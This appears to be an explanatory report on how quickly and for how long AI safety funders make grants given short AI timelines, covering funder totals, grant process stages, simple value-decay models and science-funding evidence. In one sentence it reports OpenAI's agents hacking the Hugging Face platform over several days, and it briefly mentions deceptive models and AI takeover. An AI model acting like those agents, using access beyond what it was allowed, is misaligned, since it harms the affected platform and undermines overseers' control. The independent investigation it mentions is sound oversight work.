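# Grant Speed and Grant Length in AI Safety Funding under Short Timelines

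## What do a grant's speed and length decide, and what are short timelines?

AI safety research is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence and to make AI systems do what people intend. Grants from foundations and wealthy donors fund much of it. A grant's speed is how long the funder takes to decide and pay, and its length is how long the money lasts before the recipient has to ask again. Both have become pressing because many funders in the field now have short timelines, meaning they think transformative AI is likely within a few years. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

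### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety work needs staff, computing power, equipment and offices, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. AI companies employ safety researchers, and some governments run AI safety institutes, but much of the work has no paying customer. For example, a method for catching a deceptive model helps everyone who lives alongside such models, but nobody can charge them all for it. Researchers who check on AI companies also have reason to refuse the companies' money. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days, a scientist from the nonprofit Redwood Research helped run an independent investigation. Redwood relies on philanthropic money, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

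Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million. The growth is not in dispute, though 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, is not a neutral source because it gets most of its money from Coefficient.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running tally of who gives what, kept by Manifund, an online platform for public grantmaking. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money may appear in two rows because one funder gives through another. The table shows the larger funders as of August 2026, with "est." beside the figures Manifund estimated.

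| Funder | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M (est.) | $1B | 2025: public grants only; 2026: the funder's own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M (est.) | 2026: first-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (est.) | 2026: a guess from $130M in grants announced so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 2026: the funder's stated plan |
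| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M (est.) | 2026: midpoint of a planned $20M to $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (est.) | 2026: no published total for an earlier call that year |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | New fund in 2026 |

Coefficient accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 money in the table and a little over half of the 2026 money, so its practices affect much of the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million for 2025, but that covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). Two much smaller funders, Manifund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact, matter for speed because they make rapid grants, small sums that a funder approves within days or a few weeks on a short application. Manifund grants about $6 million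 a year, and BlueDot plans to grant about $4 million in 2026.

Coefficient's grantmakers routinely told 80,000 Hours that staff time limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A slow decision may therefore mean that the applicant is waiting for a grantmaker to have time, not that there is any particular doubt about the applicant.

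The supply of money also depends on how well the AI industry does. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies have gone public, as Anthropic since has. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects that the older donors are heavily exposed to AI as well. His *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's answer of 10% but would have guessed higher. A funder's ability to keep a promise of money for 2029 may therefore depend on AI share prices.

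### One grant, from first conversation to renewal

Suppose a small research nonprofit in Britain asks Coefficient Giving for two years of salaries for four researchers. The funder's *Grantmaking Process* lists the stages and how long each took as of spring 2026.

Coefficient finds most of its recipients itself, so the process usually starts with a conversation rather than a form. A staff member, the investigator, talks to the nonprofit and may write a short note to senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea deserves a closer look, the investigation begins. It covers the case for the work, the likely difficulties, the budget, and what the nonprofit would do with more or less money. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year requests, such as the British nonprofit's request for two years of funding, take four to six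 months. Senior staff then usually decide within a week or two.

*Decision time* runs from either a complete application or a first conversation to a funder's yes or no. The two starting points can give quite different numbers for the same grant, since an applicant may spend weeks drafting a proposal after the first call. Funders that work in grant rounds, collecting applications up to a deadline and comparing them together, add another wait. An applicant who is ready in January for an April deadline waits three months, which a count from the deadline leaves out.

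The *payment delay* is the time between the funder's decision to make a grant and the arrival of the money. At Coefficient, an outside partner, often a large charity that holds donors' money, first has to run legal checks and formally approve the grant. Over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through. In 2024 the median delay was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits abroad, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad.

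Paperwork explains part of the difference. The partner usually only needs to look up an American charity's status in a tax database, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. A foreign nonprofit must submit its founding documents and go through a compliance process that commonly takes 45 to 90 days, though a certificate from an earlier check can save most of that time. A new team may not have a legal entity or bank account. Borrowing money to start early doesn't help much, because spending before the official start date doesn't count towards the grant.

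In total, the British nonprofit waits between five and a half and eight months from investigation to payment. An American nonprofit with an ordinary request would wait two to four months. Neither wait is long by the standards of philanthropy. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *Submit an application* gives six to eight months as the usual time from a first expression of interest to a decision, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation's (CIFF's) *Our grant-making process* gives an average of 15 to 20 weeks from concept note to approval. Neither figure includes the time to payment. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations and cut the number of people who must sign off.

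The nonprofit then starts the work, or at least starts hiring for it. The investigator checks in every six months or so, by phone or with a form. The nonprofit has a *commitment length* of two years, which is the period for which the funder has promised money without a new decision. Most of Coefficient's grants also carry a termination date, by which the recipient must spend the money, commit it by contract or give it back. A recipient who is running late can ask for a no-cost extension, which can move the date by half a year, for example, without adding money.

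A funder may also attach strings. Under *conditional funding* it promises money but releases it only if the recipient meets stated conditions, such as hiring targets. If the second year's money in the example depended on hiring all four researchers by month nine, the nonprofit would have two years on paper and could honestly offer its first recruit only one. (Coefficient's internal term "conditional approval" is a different thing. It means a yes that still awaits the legal checks.)

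Renewing a grant requires another investigation, similar to the first but sometimes quicker. If it takes three months, with approval and payment on top, the nonprofit has to open talks about five months before the end of its runway (the time it can keep operating on the money it already has). That is month 19 of a two-year grant, or month seven of a one-year grant, when the last of the four researchers may have only just arrived.

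### Speed and length are separate choices

How quickly a funder decides on a grant does not determine how long the grant lasts. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Short commitment | Long commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast decision** | A funder takes four days to give a student $6,000 for three months of computing time | A funder takes two weeks to promise three years of salaries to five researchers who are leaving an AI company |
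| **Slow decision** | A panel takes seven months to approve a one-year pilot study | A foundation takes nine months to choose a professor for a five-year research post |

A grant's speed mostly decides whether the right people are still available when the funder answers. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to found an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks the funder would probably have lost them with a slower process. This is a funder's account of its own success, and we can't know what would have happened with a three-month wait, but the explanation is plausible.

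A grant's length affects the recipient's plans, regardless of how quickly the funder approved it. A team with one year of funding has good reason to choose a question it can answer in nine months, and it will struggle to recruit anyone who would have to give up a permanent job. Three years of funding leaves time to try again if the first attempt fails.

In practice, longer grants tend to take longer to decide, because funders examine larger commitments more closely. Coefficient reports that it typically takes one to three months to investigate a grant, and four to six months if the grant is complex or multi-year. But funders can change this habit, and during 2026 Coefficient was speeding up its decisions while also making two- and three-year grants.

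### Short timelines

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking wrote in September 2026, in the funder's account of the changes, that it is hurrying because transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. They added that this is uncertain, and that most of the funder's work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long.

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are forecasting different events. The most aggressive prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive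 before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The group's dates move a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The November shift rests mainly on one report, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the main result.

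On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will appear. In October 2026, their median prediction was November 2030, with a spread from March 2028 to October 2036.

Specialists who answered a stricter question gave much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them in spring 2026 about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events,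 said 2047.

Recent AI progress is evidence against the later dates, though not decisive evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For example, the panel in the institute's own survey expected AI to manage software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey had closed. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) that one of them, Google DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, now expects human-level AI in two to three years.

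Still, most of the forecasts Todd checked concerned test scores and revenue. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Transformative AI is defined by how it changes society, so a series of beaten benchmarks is weaker evidence about when it will arrive than it first appears.

The spread matters to anyone planning a grant in December 2026. An eight-month wait for money would use up more than half of the time to the end of 2027, about a sixth of the time to the Metaculus median, and under 3% of the time to 2050. A five-year commitment starting in January 2027 would end 14 months after the Metaculus median but seven years before the early quartile of the institute's experts.

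## How much should a shorter timeline change a funder's choices?

A small model can roughly estimate how much a slow decision or a long project reduces a grant's value under different timelines. It is only an illustration, because its assumptions are meant to keep the arithmetic easy and several are wrong in ways that matter.

### A model of finishing in time

Suppose that transformative AI arrives at a constant yearly rate *h*, so that each year without it carries the same risk as the last. Suppose also that a project counts only if the team finishes it first. The team applies today, waits *d* years for a decision and then works for *L* years. The probability that it finishes in time is

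exp(−*h*(*d* + *L*)).

The value of *h* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years to the median arrival date. A median of three years gives *h* = 0.231, and a median of ten years gives 0.069.

Under the three-year median, a one-year project has a 79% chance of finishing in time if the funder decides at once, and a 71% chance if the decision takes six months. The wait therefore reduces the project's expected value by about 11%. This percentage is the same for any project length *L*, because the wait multiplies the chance of finishing in time by exp(−0.5*h*). With a ten-year median, the same wait reduces expected value by about 3%.

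A five-year project finishes four years later than a one-year project, so length has a larger effect. To be an equally good bet, the five-year project must be about 2.5 times as valuable at the three-year median and 1.3 times as valuable at the ten-year median.

| Median arrival | Yearly rate *h* | Value lost to a six-month wait | Value a five-year project needs, relative to a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
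| 3 years | 0.231 | 11% | 2.5 times |
| 4 years (close to the Metaculus median) | 0.173 | 8% | 2.0 times |
| 10 years | 0.069 | 3% | 1.3 times |
| 23 years (the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert) | 0.030 | 1.5% | 1.1 times |

The Metaculus and expert medians refer to different events, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

A six-month review makes up for the 11% loss if it makes the funder's grants about 12% more valuable on average, which isn't a demanding target. If a fifth of the grants would otherwise go to worthless projects, and a careful review replaces them all with good ones, the average rises by 25%. But a funder may well spot most of the bad projects in the first few weeks, and each further month of review reduces the grants' value by about 2% at the three-year median. The argument for speed therefore applies mostly to the fifth and sixth months of checking, which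 probably catch fewer bad projects than the first.

The figure of 2.5 also doesn't account for the fact that a five-year project occupies its team for five times as long as a one-year project. Suppose the same team could instead do five one-year projects in a row. At the three-year median, the first has a 79% chance of finishing in time and the last has 31%, so together they have the expected value of about 2.6 projects that are certain to finish. The five-year project also has a 31% chance. To match the short projects, its value if completed in time must be about 1.7 times the combined value of all five if completed in time, or 1.15 times at the ten-year median. Some research would pass even this harder test, namely work that can't be split into one-year projects.

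### Where the model is too simple

Research projects usually produce some results before they end. If a project produces its value evenly over time, the five-year project needs to be only 1.5 times as valuable as the one-year project at the three-year median, and 1.1 times at the ten-year median. A slow decision still reduces expected value by 11% and 3%, because it delays every result by the same six months. So only the argument against long projects depends heavily on the assumption that all the value arrives at the end.

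Nobody knows the right value of *h*, either. If a funder gives equal weight to the three-year and ten-year medians, averaging the chances of finishing in time under each gives a more accurate result than averaging the two rates. It implies that a five-year project must be 1.7 times as valuable as a one-year project, rather than 1.8 times. The gap between the two methods grows with longer projects and wider disagreement about timelines. The more accurate method always favours the long project, because that project still has a good chance of finishing if AI turns out to be slow.

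The constant rate is a strong assumption. Someone who expects nothing to happen in 2027 and most of the risk to fall in 2029 would see little harm in delaying a three-month study until next summer, but the same delay could greatly reduce the value of a two-year project.

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue against treating AGI as a hard deadline for spending. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. If a project that finishes after AGI arrives keeps half its value, the five-year project needs to be only 1.4 times as valuable as the one-year project at the three-year median, and a six-month wait costs the one-year project about 5% of its value. How much value survives will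 vary a lot between projects. A test written for a particular 2027 model may be useless two years later, while a general method for checking an AI's work could matter most just after powerful systems appear.

Hiring delays strengthen the case for longer grants, whereas the basic model favours shorter ones. Suppose a new organisation needs six months to recruit its staff and then produces results evenly. A one-year grant pays for six months of research and a five-year grant pays for four and a half years, which is nine times as much research for five times the money. After allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, at the three-year median, the five-year grant still produces 5.9 times as much research, compared with 3.3 times if there were no hiring delay. A longer grant can therefore be the better choice even under a short timeline if the organisation still has to hire the people the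 grant will pay for. This assumes that the team disperses when the one-year grant ends.

### Short commitments that the funder can renew

In the model, *L* is the length of the project. The funder can pay for a five-year project one year at a time, without promising all the money at the start.

Renewing a grant each year lets the funder stop or redirect the work when it learns something. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year, and there is a 40% chance that after one year it will be clear the project isn't working. A funder that commits to five years spends $5 million either way. A funder that renews each year spends $3.4 million on average, which leaves an average of $1.6 million for other work. The option to stop or redirect is worth more when AI is moving fast, since a new model may answer a research question or make it irrelevant. The funder's own view of the timeline may also change,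 as forecasters' views have.

Renewals also add paperwork and, more seriously, can lead a team to lose researchers. Even if each renewal took the 20 hours that Coefficient Giving reports for a typical investigation, the paperwork would take little time compared with a year's research. But if each of four renewals brings a 10% chance that a key researcher takes a safer job, the team has only a 66% chance of reaching the fifth year intact. At 3% per renewal, the chance is 89%. The researchers with the best outside offers are the most likely to leave, so the funder may lose the people it most wanted to keep.

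A funder can reduce this risk without promising five years. It could commit to two years at the start and decide at the end of each year whether to add another. The team would always know its funding for the next twelve months, and the funder would never have promised more than two years ahead. Another option is a five-year commitment with a stated review after the second year. Neither is as likely as five guaranteed years to persuade a professor to give up a permanent post. But for a team whose members can easily find other work, an early renewal may be nearly as good as a long promise, and it lets the funder change its mind.

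### How much to spend before AI arrives

A funder also has to decide how much of its money to give away in the next few years. A foundation that wants to spend a third of its capital each year must make more, bigger or longer grants, and it will struggle to do that with a six-month process.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled this decision mathematically. A single funder starts with $4 billion, their guess at the money then available for AI safety. Each year it can buy research or influence over AI developers, and whatever it saves grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Spending has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Old research loses about 3% of its relevance each year, and influence loses half its value in under three years. The chance that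 AGI goes well rises with both, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer looked for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

The table shows the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030. Some entries are ranges because the figures differ slightly between parts of the source.

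| Median arrival of AGI | Making AGI safe is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

A hard problem calls for the most spending if AGI is near and the least if it is further off. With decades to go, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but with eight years it has no time to save. Almost every figure is well above what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year. In the medium case, the best schedule scored 39% higher than spending a steady 4% with a 2030 median, and 12% higher with a 2050 median.

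These numbers are less reliable than they look. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at once, the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. So the rate of 35% is right only for a funder who is confident that AGI is both near and hard to make safe. The model also leaves out research that others would do anyway, and Cook and Corlouer expect this omission is its biggest weakness.

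Even so, forecasts have moved towards the timeline in the top row. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the Metaculus median was 2040, about ten years later than it is now. A funder who accepts the newer date has about four years left, compared with eight in the top row.

An earlier model gave much lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best plan is to spend about 3% of capital a year around the median date of AGI, and less in the decades after it. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds that the rate stays at or below 5% even on an aggressive timeline, though its author also says the model isn't correct. The rates differ partly because the funder in the earlier model also values money left over after AGI, which it can spend on other good things, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well.

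### The 2026 argument about new money

Both models assume that a funder's savings grow smoothly. The more recent argument rests on an expectation that a great deal of new money will arrive at once. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) comes from a donor who normally gives away half of each year's income and was considering dipping into savings to give more. Many Anthropic employees are sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and might soon have billions of dollars to donate. A donation made before that money arrives would probably do more, because the best projects would still be short of funding.

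At the time, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's stock market listing at June 2027, but the company went public in 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Shareholders often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, so the wait for the new money probably isn't over, though it may be short.

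MacAskill and Davidson draw almost the opposite conclusion about large donors. In the Forethought conversation, they suggest that someone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. They would spend most of the money during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress when AI systems do the research that improves AI. By then donors could pay for AI labour, so organisations could grow without the hiring delays that limit them today.

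In a draft that Forethought had shared, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N's reply in Manifund's newsletter, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), proposes 30% to 50%, mainly because waiting would shrink the donor's share of total funding. A donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the AI stock held by other future donors will have grown tenfold too. Giving of $100 billion a year would then become $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of it.

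This is a good reason not to count investment returns as a pure gain, but it isn't conclusive, because it assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving. If AI labour makes money far more productive, a donor who gives 1% of the later total could achieve more than one who gives half of today's. The argument also assumes that the new donors will give at that pace. And Manifund has a stake in the answer, since the post suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme, in which individuals receive budgets to make grants on their own judgment.

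A comment under the post quotes a harsher objection from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks money spent later will do far less good because by then people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N's answer explains much of the disagreement. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to wait until the options are clearer. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe during the intelligence explosion has little reason to wait, unless money can still buy useful safety work in the explosion's final months.

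Cook and Corlouer and Forethought disagree about how much research extra money could buy shortly before AGI. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a clear warning about six months before AGI, and guessed that doubling research spending after it would produce only about 4% more research. They expected that only a few people, perhaps all inside one AI company, would have the access and skill to contribute. Forethought expects that large numbers of AI systems will be available to hire as researchers. Cook and Corlouer accept that anyone who uses their model and expects capable AI tools in that period should assume much higher returns.

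More money may not easily make up for lost time. Carol N points out that a new organisation needs years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that funders need practice before they can give away large sums well. MacAskill similarly worries that his own argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from real events one after another, which AI labour cannot speed up. Coefficient Giving's experience offers some support for this. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it says that it was slow to act on its belief that better AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was now trying to catch up. Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress urgency because the article asks other donors for money, but an admission of its own mistake is more credible than a general appeal.

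Even if short timelines are likely, a funder may do more good by concentrating on longer ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good someone can do if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. MacAskill and Mia Taylor conclude that experienced researchers who can start today should probably focus on the 2027 case. They think funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because large sums are hard to use well before new projects and researchers are ready. They also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, but they call these rough guesses that they might reverse on another day. The delay before new projects and researchers are ready is a stronger reason not to fund only work that can finish by 2027. They also note that a funder sometimes loses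 something by postponing work meant for a later date.

Chris_Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, reports that some grantmakers are raising their spending this year so that the jump to larger sums will be less abrupt. Conrad, who funds work on alternative proteins, thinks AGI or transformative AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within one to six years. Conrad advises making more grants that hold up if timelines are short, without dropping everything else.

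Small donors, who include most of the people who might pay for rapid grants, can ignore most of this dispute because Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for them. A large funder has a harder choice, but a long commitment can let it support work now while keeping some of the money invested. If it promises five equal annual payments starting in January 2027, an organisation can begin hiring at once while four fifths of the money stays invested for the first year. However, the funder would still owe two payments after 2029, even if the work was no longer the best use of the money.

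## What does research on science funding show about fast and long grants?

Researchers know when a funder may stop paying, and they may respond by choosing projects that are less likely to fail. The comparison between annual renewals and a five-year commitment left this out by assuming that the team would attempt the same project either way. Economists have looked for this effect, and for the effects of late funding, mostly in American biomedicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, keeps detailed public records. AI safety differs from biomedicine in how quickly results appear, who pays researchers' salaries and what other jobs they can get, so the findings may not apply to it.

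### Why tolerating failure might pay

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has two years to work on a problem. A familiar method has a 60% chance of producing a solid result each year. An untested method has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it produces a solid result in the first year and one worth five times as much in the second. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method for the second year. Counting a solid result as one unit, the familiar method is worth 1.2 units on average and trying the untested method first is worth 2.2, so the funder should want the researcher to try the untested one.

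Suppose the funder renews the grant after a year only if the researcher has a result. The familiar method gives the researcher a 60% chance of keeping the lab open, and the untested method gives 30%. Most people with a salary at stake would choose the familiar method.

The economist Gustavo Manso worked out what kind of contract avoids this problem. As Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) explain in *Incentives and Creativity*, the funder should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. In the example, a guaranteed second year removes the penalty for trying the untested method, and a reward that depends on the final results, such as another grant, discourages the researcher from coasting. Prompt feedback also helps, because the researcher wastes less time on an idea that isn't working. Keeping the guarantee is hard for the funder, which may have a better use for the money after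 a failed first year. But the funder gets bolder research only if the researcher believes it won't take the money back.

The theory doesn't depend on any particular grant length. A five-year grant with a strict test every year would discourage exploration about as much as five one-year grants, and a one-year grant with a reliably lenient renewal might encourage it. Not all theorists emphasize guarantees. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) review the theory of grantmaking and stress that staged grants, which release money in steps, promote its productive use. They also say that economists have done too little research on how the stages interact.

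Some evidence suggests that NIH renewals penalise risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) analysed more than 100,000 R01s, the NIH's standard research grants, from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far the work departed from the investigator's earlier research and how much it stood out from the rest of the field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Azoulay asked the NIH to run randomised trials of its review process and to open its records of applications, which would show whether the same penalty exists when scientists first apply.

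In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong data by the time of renewal. He had the data within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. We can't tell from one success how many other scientists followed their reviewers' advice.

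AI safety funders would create the same problem if they judged renewals mainly by recent output. A grantmaker who knows the field well can recognise a good attempt that failed, but researchers have to trust that this will happen, and those applying for their first renewal have little reason to trust it.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay and colleagues tested Manso's theory on scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder whose terms are close to what the theory recommends.

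| | Typical NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 years, sometimes up to 5 | 5 years, usually renewed at least once |
| First renewal | Like any other review | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | The money stops | Two more years of support while the lab looks for other funding |
| Purpose | A particular project | Whatever the scientist chooses to study |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |

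The institute was lenient in practice as well as in policy. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A strong publication record improved a scientist's chances of renewal only at the second review. The renewal process took six weeks, compared with at least three months for an NIH grant.

The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. Before appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in their field, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore dropped 49 people who had no close match, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes group, and compared how each group's output changed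 over time.

On this comparison, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The Howard Hughes scientists also moved to newer topics and returned less often to their old ones. They had more failures too, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This last result is hard to explain if the institute simply picked rising stars, who should have had fewer failures. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the judges may instead have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks.

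The bigger weakness is that the institute changed everything in the table at once and also gave its scientists generous budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. So the study supports the whole combination but can't show what five guaranteed years would achieve without the extra money, the freedom or the lenient review. The science blog Nintil points out that R01 grants now run for five years and Howard Hughes appointments for seven, which isn't a large difference. If NIH grantees are still more cautious, grant length is probably not the main reason.

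The gains also took years to appear, which matters to a funder with short timelines. The two groups had similar output for three years after appointment, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Under the earlier model's three-year median, transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving within four years. Some of the delay was probably time spent learning a new field. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former Howard Hughes investigators, and some had waited until their first renewal to branch out, so even a five-year promise from a lenient funder didn't immediately make them feel safe.

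AI safety researchers would have to get there faster. They may well do so, since an experiment on a language model can take days, while a mouse study can take years, and AI researchers usually post results online without waiting for a journal. The other conditions are harder to meet. The institute chose only people with exceptional records, and few people in a young field have long records. Its detailed feedback also took a lot of senior scientists' time, and senior researchers in AI safety are already busy.

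Most grants produce something in less than four years. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked older US federal research grants from their starting dates. About 35% of National Science Foundation grants and 25% of NIH grants produced at least half of their eventual papers within the first year. Within two years, the shares were about a half and a third. These figures make it less plausible that all of a long project's value arrives at the end, the assumption that counted most against five-year projects. But they exaggerate how much the new money achieved early on because, as Nintil notes, scientists have usually done part of the proposed work before they apply.

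Early output also strongly predicted later output, so a funder can learn something from a second-year review. But a team exploring a new direction, as the Howard Hughes scientists did, may look ordinary at that point.

### What professors say they would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used hypothetical grants to separate the effects of length and money. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 large American research universities and asked each to imagine receiving an unexpected grant. They varied the amount at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger ongoing projects, or more accurate results.

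Doubling a grant's length reduced the share of professors who chose faster work by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. Length had no clear effect on risk on average, but each doubling raised tenured professors' interest in riskier projects by about seven percentage points relative to that of untenured professors. Myers told Nature that a professor whose job comes up for renewal every year cares more about performing in the next year or two than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten.

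Compared with smaller grants, larger ones pushed professors towards expanding what they were already doing rather than taking new directions. Neither the length nor the size of a grant affected their interest in accuracy.

All these effects are small for the changes that funders actually make. In 2015 one part of the NIH introduced a grant that was about 30% longer than the standard one and 10% to 20% smaller. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving this grant instead of a standard one would change the chance that a professor chose any given strategy by about one percentage point.

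Myers and Tham also asked professors how much money they would give up for more time. The average answer was about $57,000 for each extra year, or 7% of an average grant of $782,000. They then divided the professors into five groups by traits that should affect how they value time, such as age and how easily they could raise other money. The group most interested in time would give up about $71,000 for each extra year, and the least interested group about $44,000.

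From this they conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners then do. That is reasonable, but the experiment directly measured only the effect on what winners do. Nobody in the survey had to decide whether to apply for a grant, so the claim about applicants is inferred from differences in respondents' preferences.

The survey has other limits. Only 3.3% of the professors emailed completed the survey, although their grant and publication records were similar to those of the professors who didn't. Their answers had no consequences. Because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, the results show only how priorities shifted. A grant that made someone both bolder and faster might therefore appear to have no effect.

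European evidence on job security suggests the opposite. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found that winning a European Research Council grant made early-career scientists more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research. It found no such effect for advanced researchers. That study compared having a grant with not having one, while Myers and Tham compared long grants with short ones, so both results could be right. An early-career scientist may need a first large grant to try anything risky, but then gain little from an extra year of funding.

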